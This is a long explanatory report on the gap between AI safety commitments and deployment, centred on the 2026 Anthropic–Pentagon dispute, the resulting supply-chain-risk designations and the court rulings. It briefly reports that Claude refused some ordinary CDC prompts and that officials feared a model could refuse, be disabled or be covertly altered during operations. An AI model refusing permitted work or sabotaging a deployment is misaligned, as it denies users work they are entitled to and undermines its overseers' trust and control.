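# The gap between AI safety commitments and actual deployment decisions by governments and laboratories

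## What is an AI safety commitment, and who can enforce it?

An AI safety commitment is a public statement in which a company that develops AI, or a government that uses it, accepts a limit on its own conduct or its customers' conduct. The limit may concern a use (no weapons design), a product (no release of a model that fails certain tests) or a procedure (an outside audit by a certain date). The limit applies to deployment decisions, in which a company releases a model or sells access to it, or an official uses it for a task.

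Most of these commitments are voluntary, meaning that no court or regulator can enforce the public promise itself. A company may still keep its word because customers or staff care about it, and a voluntary rule becomes enforceable when someone writes it into a contract. The difference between voluntary and enforceable rules mattered in practice in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) told the AI company Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models and Anthropic refused.

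The four main kinds of commitment differ in who writes them, who can change them, who can see a breach and what happens after one.

### Usage policies

A usage policy sets out a developer's rules for what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider or reseller. It prohibits uses ranging from spam to weapons. For example, users may not build targeting software with Claude or use it to track a person's movements without consent.

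A usage policy binds a customer only through a contract. A business that signs up with OpenAI, for example, accepts its *Business Terms*, which incorporate the usage policies, so a breach of the policies is also a breach of the agreement. As a rule, only the parties to that agreement can enforce it. If a customer violates the policies by using a model to track someone, the person tracked may have a claim under privacy law but ordinarily has none under the policies.

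A developer can change its usage rules whenever it likes. The changelog at the foot of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has fourteen entries between February 2021 and October 2026. The developer also looks for breaches and decides the penalty. At Anthropic, a Safeguards Team monitors use, and the company may warn a user or slow, suspend or close the account. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and it lets users appeal.

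Government customers often get different rules from everyone else. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for them if it judges that the contract and the safeguards (technical measures that limit a model's use) adequately address the potential harms. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example and lists factors the company weighs, including the agency's legal authorities, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight it faces. OpenAI forbids national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses without its review and approval, and grants exceptions case by case.

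The policy on a laboratory's website is a poor guide to what a particular ministry may do. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found that Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one. As of January 2026, the Pentagon policy permitted offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

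### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework restricts the developer, whereas a usage policy restricts the customer. The framework is a published plan for testing the company's strongest models and for what the company will do if those models reach dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are two examples.

The nearest thing to a common specification is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to assess the risks of its models before deployment and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. It also promised to explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds and what it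 would do if a model crossed one. If no mitigation was good enough, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company tests a new model and finds that it gives such help. It adds filters that block the relevant requests, tests again, and releases the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold.

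The company makes every judgment in that sequence. It sets the threshold, arranges the tests and decides whether the filters are good enough. It may take advice on the threshold from its home government "as appropriate", and it may later change its approach if it publicly explains why. Signatories may withhold details from the public where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but they promised to share more with trusted bodies such as their governments.

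The Seoul text sets no penalty for a breach and names no body that could impose one. Unlike a usage policy, which a customer signs, a framework is a promise to the public.

### Joint pledges to governments

The Seoul commitments are themselves an example of another kind of commitment, in which several companies make the same promise to a government. The best-known earlier case is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains eight promises:

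- to have people inside and outside the company attack its models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming");
- to work toward sharing information about risks with governments and other companies;
- to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- to reward outsiders who report flaws;
- to develop ways for users to tell when audio or images come from AI;
- to report publicly on what models can and cannot do;
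- to prioritise research on risks to society;
- to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Seven companies signed the voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

The scope clause limited promises that mentioned particular models to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. Read literally, it allowed a company just behind the leaders to keep releasing models without triggering those promises. Wang and colleagues note that the White House changed the threshold for the September round, covering models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

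The companies intended the pledge to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground, but nobody was assigned to check compliance in the meantime. Fortune (2023) reported that some of the promises called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The pledge also did not define when a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues had to turn its eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators to measure compliance. They had to rely on what companies chose to disclose, although only the promise on public reporting required any disclosure. A company that did the work in private would therefore score zero, the same as one that did nothing.

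The Seoul pledge is somewhat easier to check because it required companies to publish a document. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company that had not yet published a framework was to do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Anyone can check whether a framework exists, but it is much harder to tell whether the company follows it.

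The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the Trump administration's term for AI. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: a company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent external assessor review it, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The accord creates no regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

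In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The accord settles who will audit, which the 2023 pledge left open, though each company hires its own auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

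### Governments' rules for themselves

Governments also write rules for their own use of AI, usually as executive orders, memoranda or departmental directives. President Biden issued a broad executive order on AI in October 2023 and a memorandum on AI and national security a year later. These rules have a force inside government that a company's pledge lacks, because a superior can order an official to comply. By July 2024, federal agencies had by their own account completed every action due within 270 days of the executive order, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

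An executive order is binding, but its weakness is that any sitting president can withdraw it. The *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now carries the label "defunct" in AGORA. Wang and colleagues observe that the government rescinded the order but never undid the voluntary commitments.

Breaches are visible mainly to the agency that commits them, and to internal inspectors, legislators and sometimes courts. In secret programmes, few people can see them. The consequences depend on whether the rule is based on a statute that someone can invoke in court or only on an instruction that a superior may choose not to enforce.

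A government's rules can also conflict with a developer's limits. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, instructed his department to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for buying AI services. Such a term lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits, even if the developer's usage policy prohibits it.

### How a model reaches a government user

Whether a developer's limit on a model applies to the official using it depends on how the government obtains the model. The simplest way is a direct contract with the developer. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later Anthropic announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, to supply all three branches.

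Government agencies often get AI models through an intermediary. A prime contractor, the company that contracts directly with the government, may supply another company's model inside its own product. The developer's terms are then in its contract with the prime contractor, and they bind the agency only if the prime contractor includes them in its own contract with the agency. A cloud provider that hosts the model and sells access to it can be in the same position.

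A classified network is a separate computer system for secret information, and a model can reach it by any of these routes. Anthropic went through an 18-month vetting process before the Pentagon cleared it to support classified work. The District Court found that Anthropic's part in deployment on Pentagon systems ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, and that the company cannot view the Pentagon's prompts. The court described the usage policy for this work as "a purely contractual limit". On a classified network, the developer depends on the customer to report breaches that it could watch for itself on an ordinary commercial account.

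### Five ways a commitment fails to decide the outcome

A commitment and a deployment decision can come apart in five ways. The examples that follow are hypothetical.

Someone with more power may override the commitment. Suppose a developer's contract with a defence ministry prohibits using its AI to select targets. The ministry threatens to bar the company from all public work, so the developer deletes the clause.

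A commitment may stay in place but go unenforced. For example, a police force could accept a ban on using a developer's model to identify demonstrators from photographs, then install the model on its own closed network and use it for that anyway. The developer might never find out, or it might find out and not enforce the ban because it wants to keep the customer.

A company can rewrite its commitment before the commitment stops it from releasing a model. For example, its framework might require it to hold back any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. If a test in March suggests that the next model can do this, the company could publish a new framework with a higher threshold in April and release the model in May, in full compliance with the new framework.

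A commitment's wording may forbid very little. For example, a welfare agency that promises no algorithm will stop a benefit "on its own" could still comply if a clerk approved four hundred of the model's recommendations a day.

Finally, the customer may choose another supplier. For example, an immigration agency might want to monitor the social media accounts of visa holders. If one laboratory refuses but a rival agrees, the monitoring could still start a month later. The first laboratory would have kept its promise and avoided taking part, but if the promise was meant to prevent the monitoring, it would have failed.

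Cases can fall under more than one of these headings. A company that rewrites its policy the week after a minister threatens it has arguably also been overridden. But rewriting a promise and breaking one are different failures, and critics of AI companies sometimes treat them as the same. A company breaks a promise when it acts against the text in force. If it rewrites the promise first, its conduct matches the text, and critics can object only to the change itself, based on its timing, the reasons the company gave, and who had relied on the old version. Some rewrites are justified. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to revise their approaches because the science was still developing, and a company that finds its threshold measures the wrong thing should replace it.

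The remedies also differ. An auditor with access to the company's records could catch a broken promise, but would find nothing wrong in the cyberattack example, because the company met its framework on the day of release. Preventing that outcome would require restricting the amendment, for instance with a notice period long enough that the old threshold still applied in May.

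## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In the hypothetical defence ministry case, the developer deleted its clause to keep its public-sector work. Anthropic faced much the same threat in February 2026 and refused to drop its two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. By October, the Pentagon no longer used Claude.

The best evidence on the dispute is an order that Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026. She had the emails between the two sides, sworn statements and the Pentagon's file. Neither side disputed the facts she set out, except where she noted otherwise. News reports cover some episodes in more detail, but they rely heavily on anonymous officials.

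### Claude's place in the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon used it "in connection with various military operations", according to an order by the federal appeals court in Washington, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon also had access to Claude Gov, the versions of the model made for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, including Palantir, a software company with extensive Pentagon contracts. The July 2025 agreement was meant to spread AI across the department.

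The usage policy for this work contained the two restrictions throughout. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its brief to the appeals court that, to its knowledge, the Pentagon did not object to them when it started using Claude Gov. Lin found that government customers had praised Claude's performance, and that the Pentagon identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026. The one earlier problem the government's lawyers could point to was that in 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the record contains no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

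By early 2026 Claude was the only large AI model available on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). This gave Anthropic more bargaining power than a supplier usually has and gave the Pentagon reason to worry about depending on one company.

### What each side wanted

The disagreement began with GenAI.mil, a new platform that gives military staff access to commercial AI models on unclassified systems. During talks in autumn 2025 (September, by Anthropic's account) about putting Claude on the platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. It wanted a clause that would let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

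Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions. Its policy for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations, so the company was not objecting to military work in general. It kept two restrictions, for different reasons.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that an error could kill American troops or civilians. Better models could eventually resolve that objection. Its objection to mass surveillance was also partly about reliability, since Anthropic thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But the company also argued that existing law was not written for what AI can do with very large amounts of personal data, an objection that becomes stronger as models improve. For example, an agency may lawfully hold millions of records that its staff could never read, and a model could read all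 of them.

The Pentagon could reject both restrictions without disputing any of this. It held that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Hegseth's "any lawful use" instruction of 9 January turned the demand into general policy, so exempting Anthropic would now have meant making an exception to his own order.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. They exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed a military operation, and he offered several times to help it move to another supplier if it preferred. The two sides disagreed on a fairly narrow question, whether a company could refuse two uses and remain a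 supplier. Both accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its suppliers.

The emails stayed polite, but the public argument grew less polite. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against democracies abusing AI, and he discussed the subject in a New York Times interview on 12 February. Hegseth said that the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

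### The Venezuela operation

On 3 January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Two people with knowledge of the matter told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation, though Axios could not confirm what the model did. A person familiar with the assault told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the military had used Claude and Palantir's technology to prepare for it.

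The quarrel was about a conversation after the raid. A senior defence official told the Inquirer that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the raid. The Palantir executive then told the Pentagon about the question, saying it implied that Anthropic might have disapproved. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reports that the conversation took place at a regular check-in between the two companies.

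Anthropic told Axios that it had not discussed the use of Claude for specific operations with the Pentagon. It said it had not discussed this with Palantir or other partners either, "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". A spokesman also denied that the company had expressed concern.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's wording does not rule out a technical question about the raid, and the officials were alarmed by the attitude they thought lay behind the question. They got that impression second-hand, from a Palantir executive's interpretation of what an Anthropic executive meant.

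Even with the court record, the evidence that Anthropic disapproved of the Venezuela raid is thin. In a sworn declaration of 17 March, Michael cited a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor that supported an operation. Lin did not name the operation, but the description matches the Venezuela story. She found nothing to show whether the executive had doubted Claude's ability to do the job, the legality or morality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop Claude's use in the operation. Neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company did not object to that use.

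Michael has given a reason for alarm that does not depend on what the executive meant. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he said on a podcast that he wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused a request during the next such operation. He took the question to Hegseth, and the leadership realised how far it depended on one supplier with no alternative. That is a reasonable worry for a military, and the usual answer is to buy from a second supplier, which the Pentagon also did.

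### The ultimatum

On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth in Washington. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not say that Anthropic's models were unsafe or insecure.

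He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and made two threats. The first was to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Before the deadline, one official told Fox News that many senior colleagues were starting to see the company as a supply chain risk. The second threat was to obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national defence requires.

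The threats make more sense as two ways of pressing Anthropic to sign than as judgments about security, because it is hard to see how one company could be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, but that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably. He said the company could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

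### The ban and the designations

President Trump responded at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline. In a social media post, he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period.

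Hegseth posted his own order a little over an hour later. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the order would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this ban on commercial activity. Within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon.

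Hegseth followed up on 3 March by signing two formal designations under the procurement laws Section 3252 and Section 4713, and Anthropic received notice of both the next day. The supporting analysis was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who was still the Pentagon's chief negotiator with the company. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, when it asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", when it used the talks for publicity, and when its leaders questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

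In a memorandum dated 5 March (6 March according to Anthropic's brief), the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. According to Anthropic, Hegseth also cancelled the $200 million agreement. But in the California case, government lawyers argued that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin replied that this only reflected her preliminary injunction of 26 March, which had suspended the measures before her court.

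### How other agencies followed

Civilian agencies began dropping Anthropic before the designations. On the day of Trump's post, the General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, a platform it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorise a Claude model. The Treasury announced on 2 March that it was ending all use, and the National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

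Compliance varied, though. Lin found that eight civilian agencies had ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products, most within hours. Besides those already named, the eight included the Department of Homeland Security and the agency that regulates housing finance. Five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had suspended access or taken other steps without a clear final decision. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence that the Social Security Administration or the Federal Reserve Board had acted.

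The two restrictions are very unlikely to have limited the work of a housing regulator, which has no obvious use for autonomous weapons. The contract dispute was irrelevant to most of these agencies, and they dropped Claude because the president told them to.

The measures also affected Anthropic's private customers. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about being associated with it. Anthropic, a party to the case, estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stood. The government cited press reports of Anthropic's growth in April and June in response, but Lin gave them little weight because her injunction was already in force by then.

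### Facts that fit neither story well

The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic had become a hostile company that might sabotage its own software. Yet on the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received notice of the designations later that day. Government lawyers argued that the continued talks showed that the Pentagon was not punishing the company for its public statements. Lin drew the opposite conclusion, that officials were willing to make a quiet deal once they had made a public example of Anthropic. On either reading, a negotiator who feared sabotage would have had little reason to pursue the contract.

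The phase-out raises a similar difficulty. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, and Ma reports that the military kept using Claude during the war with Iran. This was largely because the Pentagon could not quickly replace its only classified model. But officials still accepted the alleged danger for months, in wartime, on their most sensitive systems.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and on 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to use the model. The injunction had by then lifted Trump's ban, and defensive cybersecurity falls outside both of Anthropic's restrictions, so the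 government could consistently want Mythos while rejecting the company's contract terms. Its interest in the model was much harder to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic might poison its models. In September, Anthropic joined Trump's safety accord.

Anthropic's account is also open to question. The company described its restrictions as two fixed limits that gave it no part in military decisions. But Michael stated in a declaration that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" to seek an exception to one of the limits.

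Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* describes a similar dispute about missile defence. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Amodei's answer amounted to saying that the Pentagon could call and the company would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. It also told the appeals court that it had never asked for an approval role.

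Lin treated the reported remark as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, the offer made the Pentagon's complaint more plausible. A commander knows in advance what a fixed ban in the contract forbids, but if the supplier can waive the ban by telephone, the commander has to ask for a decision each time. This is close to the veto that Hegseth objected to, although Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its decision.

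Amodei was also blunter in private than in his public statement. In a memo to staff on 27 February, which the news site The Information published on 4 March, he reportedly called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" and attributed Anthropic's treatment partly to its failure to support Trump. The Pentagon cited the memo in court, but nothing suggests that its officials knew of it when they made the designations.

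### The removal of Claude

The California injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and it did not cover the designation under Section 4713. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The removal therefore continued.

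Moving the Pentagon's work off Anthropic took longer than planned. Both Hegseth's six months and the 180-day deadline ran out around the end of August, but on 10 September Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the work to other suppliers and would finish by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that the work on Palantir's systems had moved "months ago". Those systems included the Maven Smart System, on which the military had used Claude to sort and analyse intelligence.

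The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reports that the removal was about two months late because Claude was built into several systems. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) puts the delay at more than a month, which fits the dates better.

Michael said that the change had "been great". He said military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He is not a neutral judge, and he offered no test results. Another US official told Vincent that he pays for Claude at home, where he can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. But he was complaining about features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents, so his comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

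Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the appeals court upheld the Section 4713 designation on 25 September. Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October, and the case was still open in November. A win for Anthropic would remove the designation but would not bring the Pentagon back as a customer. Anthropic has not asked any court to make the Pentagon buy Claude, and it accepts that the department may choose another supplier.

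## What legal powers can a government use against a supplier that sets limits?

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could switch to another supplier, but sued over the measures that went further. It filed two cases on 9 March 2026 because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes that must be challenged in different courts. It won the case in California and lost the one in Washington.

American officials have several powers against a supplier whose terms they dislike, ranging in severity from refusing to buy from it to ordering it to deliver.

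### Refusing to buy and ending a contract

No company has a right to a government contract. An agency must follow the rules on competition, but within those rules it can choose its suppliers and set its terms, as the Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* in 1940. It does not have to give a company a hearing before rejecting it.

Ending an existing contract is only slightly harder. Federal contracts usually let the government end them for its own convenience if it pays for the work already done. A supplier that thinks the agency has broken the contract can generally sue for money, but it cannot force the agency to keep buying. The Pentagon has used both powers on Anthropic, moving its work to the AI developer's competitors and, by Anthropic's account, cancelling the $200 million agreement.

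The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits both powers. An agency may not drop a supplier for speaking out on a public matter unless the agency's interests as a customer outweigh the supplier's right to speak. The Supreme Court set this test in *Pickering v. Board of Education*, a 1968 case about a teacher, and later extended it to contractors. At a hearing in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a government lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unlawful. Judge Lin wrote that the law had already settled the question.

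The rule protects critics but does little for a supplier that only refuses a clause. An agency that declines to buy because the supplier won't accept a term is making an ordinary purchasing decision.

A harsher measure is debarment, which shuts a company out of federal contracts generally and stops contractors from giving it most subcontracts above $45,000. Debarment has set procedures, including notice and a chance to respond. The Pentagon did not use it against Anthropic. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* contrasts these ordinary channels with the rarely used procurement law that the Pentagon chose.

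### Exclusion under Section 3252

In 2010, Congress passed what became Section 3252 because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left Pentagon systems open to attack. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a company from supplying national security systems, such as those used in intelligence, military command or weapons. The exclusion can extend to subcontractors. According to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), the Pentagon may direct contractors to leave out a particular source, or may itself withhold consent to a subcontract. The law gives the secretary no power over other agencies' purchases or over contractors' unrelated business.

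Before excluding a company, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also explain the decision to committees of Congress. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The statute does not require him to warn the company first, which makes sense if the company is a front for a foreign intelligence service.

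The Pentagon had never used the supply chain risk designation against an American company before March 2026, according to Quartz (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the designation covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services. The Pentagon therefore excluded Claude even from tasks that the two restrictions could never affect, such as summarising maintenance manuals on a weapons system's network.

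### Exclusion under Section 4713

Section 4713 dates from 2018 and is available to agency heads generally. An agency head can use it to bar the agency's own contracts with a supplier, as well as subcontracts that use the supplier to do work for the agency. It requires the same two written findings as Section 3252.

The company has more procedural rights, at least on paper. The agency must give it notice and a chance to respond before deciding. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency may act first and give notice as soon as practicable afterwards. The company then has 60 days to challenge the exclusion in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review it.

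The 2018 Act also allows exclusion orders that can apply across agencies. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reported in spring 2026 that the government had issued no such order against Anthropic. The designation under Section 4713 covered the Pentagon's own supply chain.

The two statutes define a supply chain risk in similar language, but they differ at the points that decided the litigation.

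| Part of the definition | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the act affects | the design, production, operation or maintenance of a national security system, among other stages | the same stages, plus disposal and retirement, of covered information technology |
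| The purpose or result | to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" how the system works | to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works, or the information on it |

An adversary is hostile by definition, whereas "any person" includes a loyal domestic supplier. "Subvert" also implies an attempt to undermine something. "Manipulate" is ambiguous because it can mean either improperly influencing someone or simply operating something.

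The other verbs in Section 4713 can support either meaning. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" suggest that Congress had hostile acts in mind throughout. But Congress applied "maliciously" to only one verb, and when it wrote the 2018 law, it replaced the two words in Section 3252 that most clearly implied hostility.

### Banning contractors' other business

Hegseth's post of 27 February went beyond both statutes by forbidding anyone who did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. This was a secondary boycott, which pressures a company through its customers and partners. Hegseth gave Anthropic no notice and no way to appeal within the Pentagon.

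Government lawyers conceded that the ban had no statutory basis and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. She refused. The Pentagon had never withdrawn the order and could enforce it quietly by giving no further contracts to firms that kept working with Anthropic. At an earlier hearing, its lawyer had declined to agree to an injunction against the ban and said that the department "will take action as needed". Much of the harm from an unlawful order can also occur before a court strikes it down. Several law firms had already suggested to clients that they reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

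### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 would have forced the supplier to do business with the government, whereas an exclusion would have barred it from doing so. The Act lets the president require a company to accept and perform contracts he considers necessary for national defence, ahead of work for other customers. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The company gets no hearing before an order takes effect, though it can ask the agency for an exception or go to court.

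It is unclear whether the Act could have given the Pentagon what it wanted. The military already had Claude and wanted two contract terms removed. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may generally reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's usual terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of its usual terms. If the Pentagon had demanded a version of Claude with different training, Anthropic could have replied that it sold no such product. Neither court had to decide these questions.

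The government has used only the Act's information-gathering powers on AI developers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on them to make companies report on the training and testing of their most powerful models. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to compel Anthropic. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, concluded that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by 27 February in favour of the designation and the government-wide ban.

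### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, which means she saw no factual dispute that needed a trial. Her ruling covered Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's post and the designation under Section 3252.

#### Retaliation

To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those measures. The government did not contest the deterrent effect but argued that statements tied to a contract negotiation are not protected speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had been discussing how far the government should use AI for war and surveillance, which is a public question even if a contract negotiation prompted it.

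The evidence of motive was unusually direct. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same to a company that refused the clause without going public, but Lin found that it had not proved this. Officials had worked under the two restrictions for two years, and none had raised a supply chain risk until the talks became public. She also relied on a court filing in which the government said it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", and concluded from it that signing the clause would not have protected Anthropic.

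That inference is the weakest part of her reasoning. Hegseth's ultimatum and Michael's email of 4 March suggest that signing would have ended the dispute. The insults and the breadth of the measures, which reached agencies with no military role, better support her finding.

The government also asked the court to apply the more lenient *Pickering* test. Lin held that the test did not apply, because a customer does not forbid third parties from trading with a supplier, and that the government would have failed it anyway.

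#### Due process

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair procedure before taking away certain interests. Damage to reputation does not trigger this requirement by itself, but it does when combined with the loss of a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal work.

Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". Under that decision, the government must notify a company before applying such a label, disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a written reply, unless it can show particular urgency. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued.

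A warning might have changed the result. Michael assumed in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, a claim the government later stopped defending. He still cited the risk of a shutdown during an operation in a declaration of 17 March, but a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model.

#### The limits of the statute

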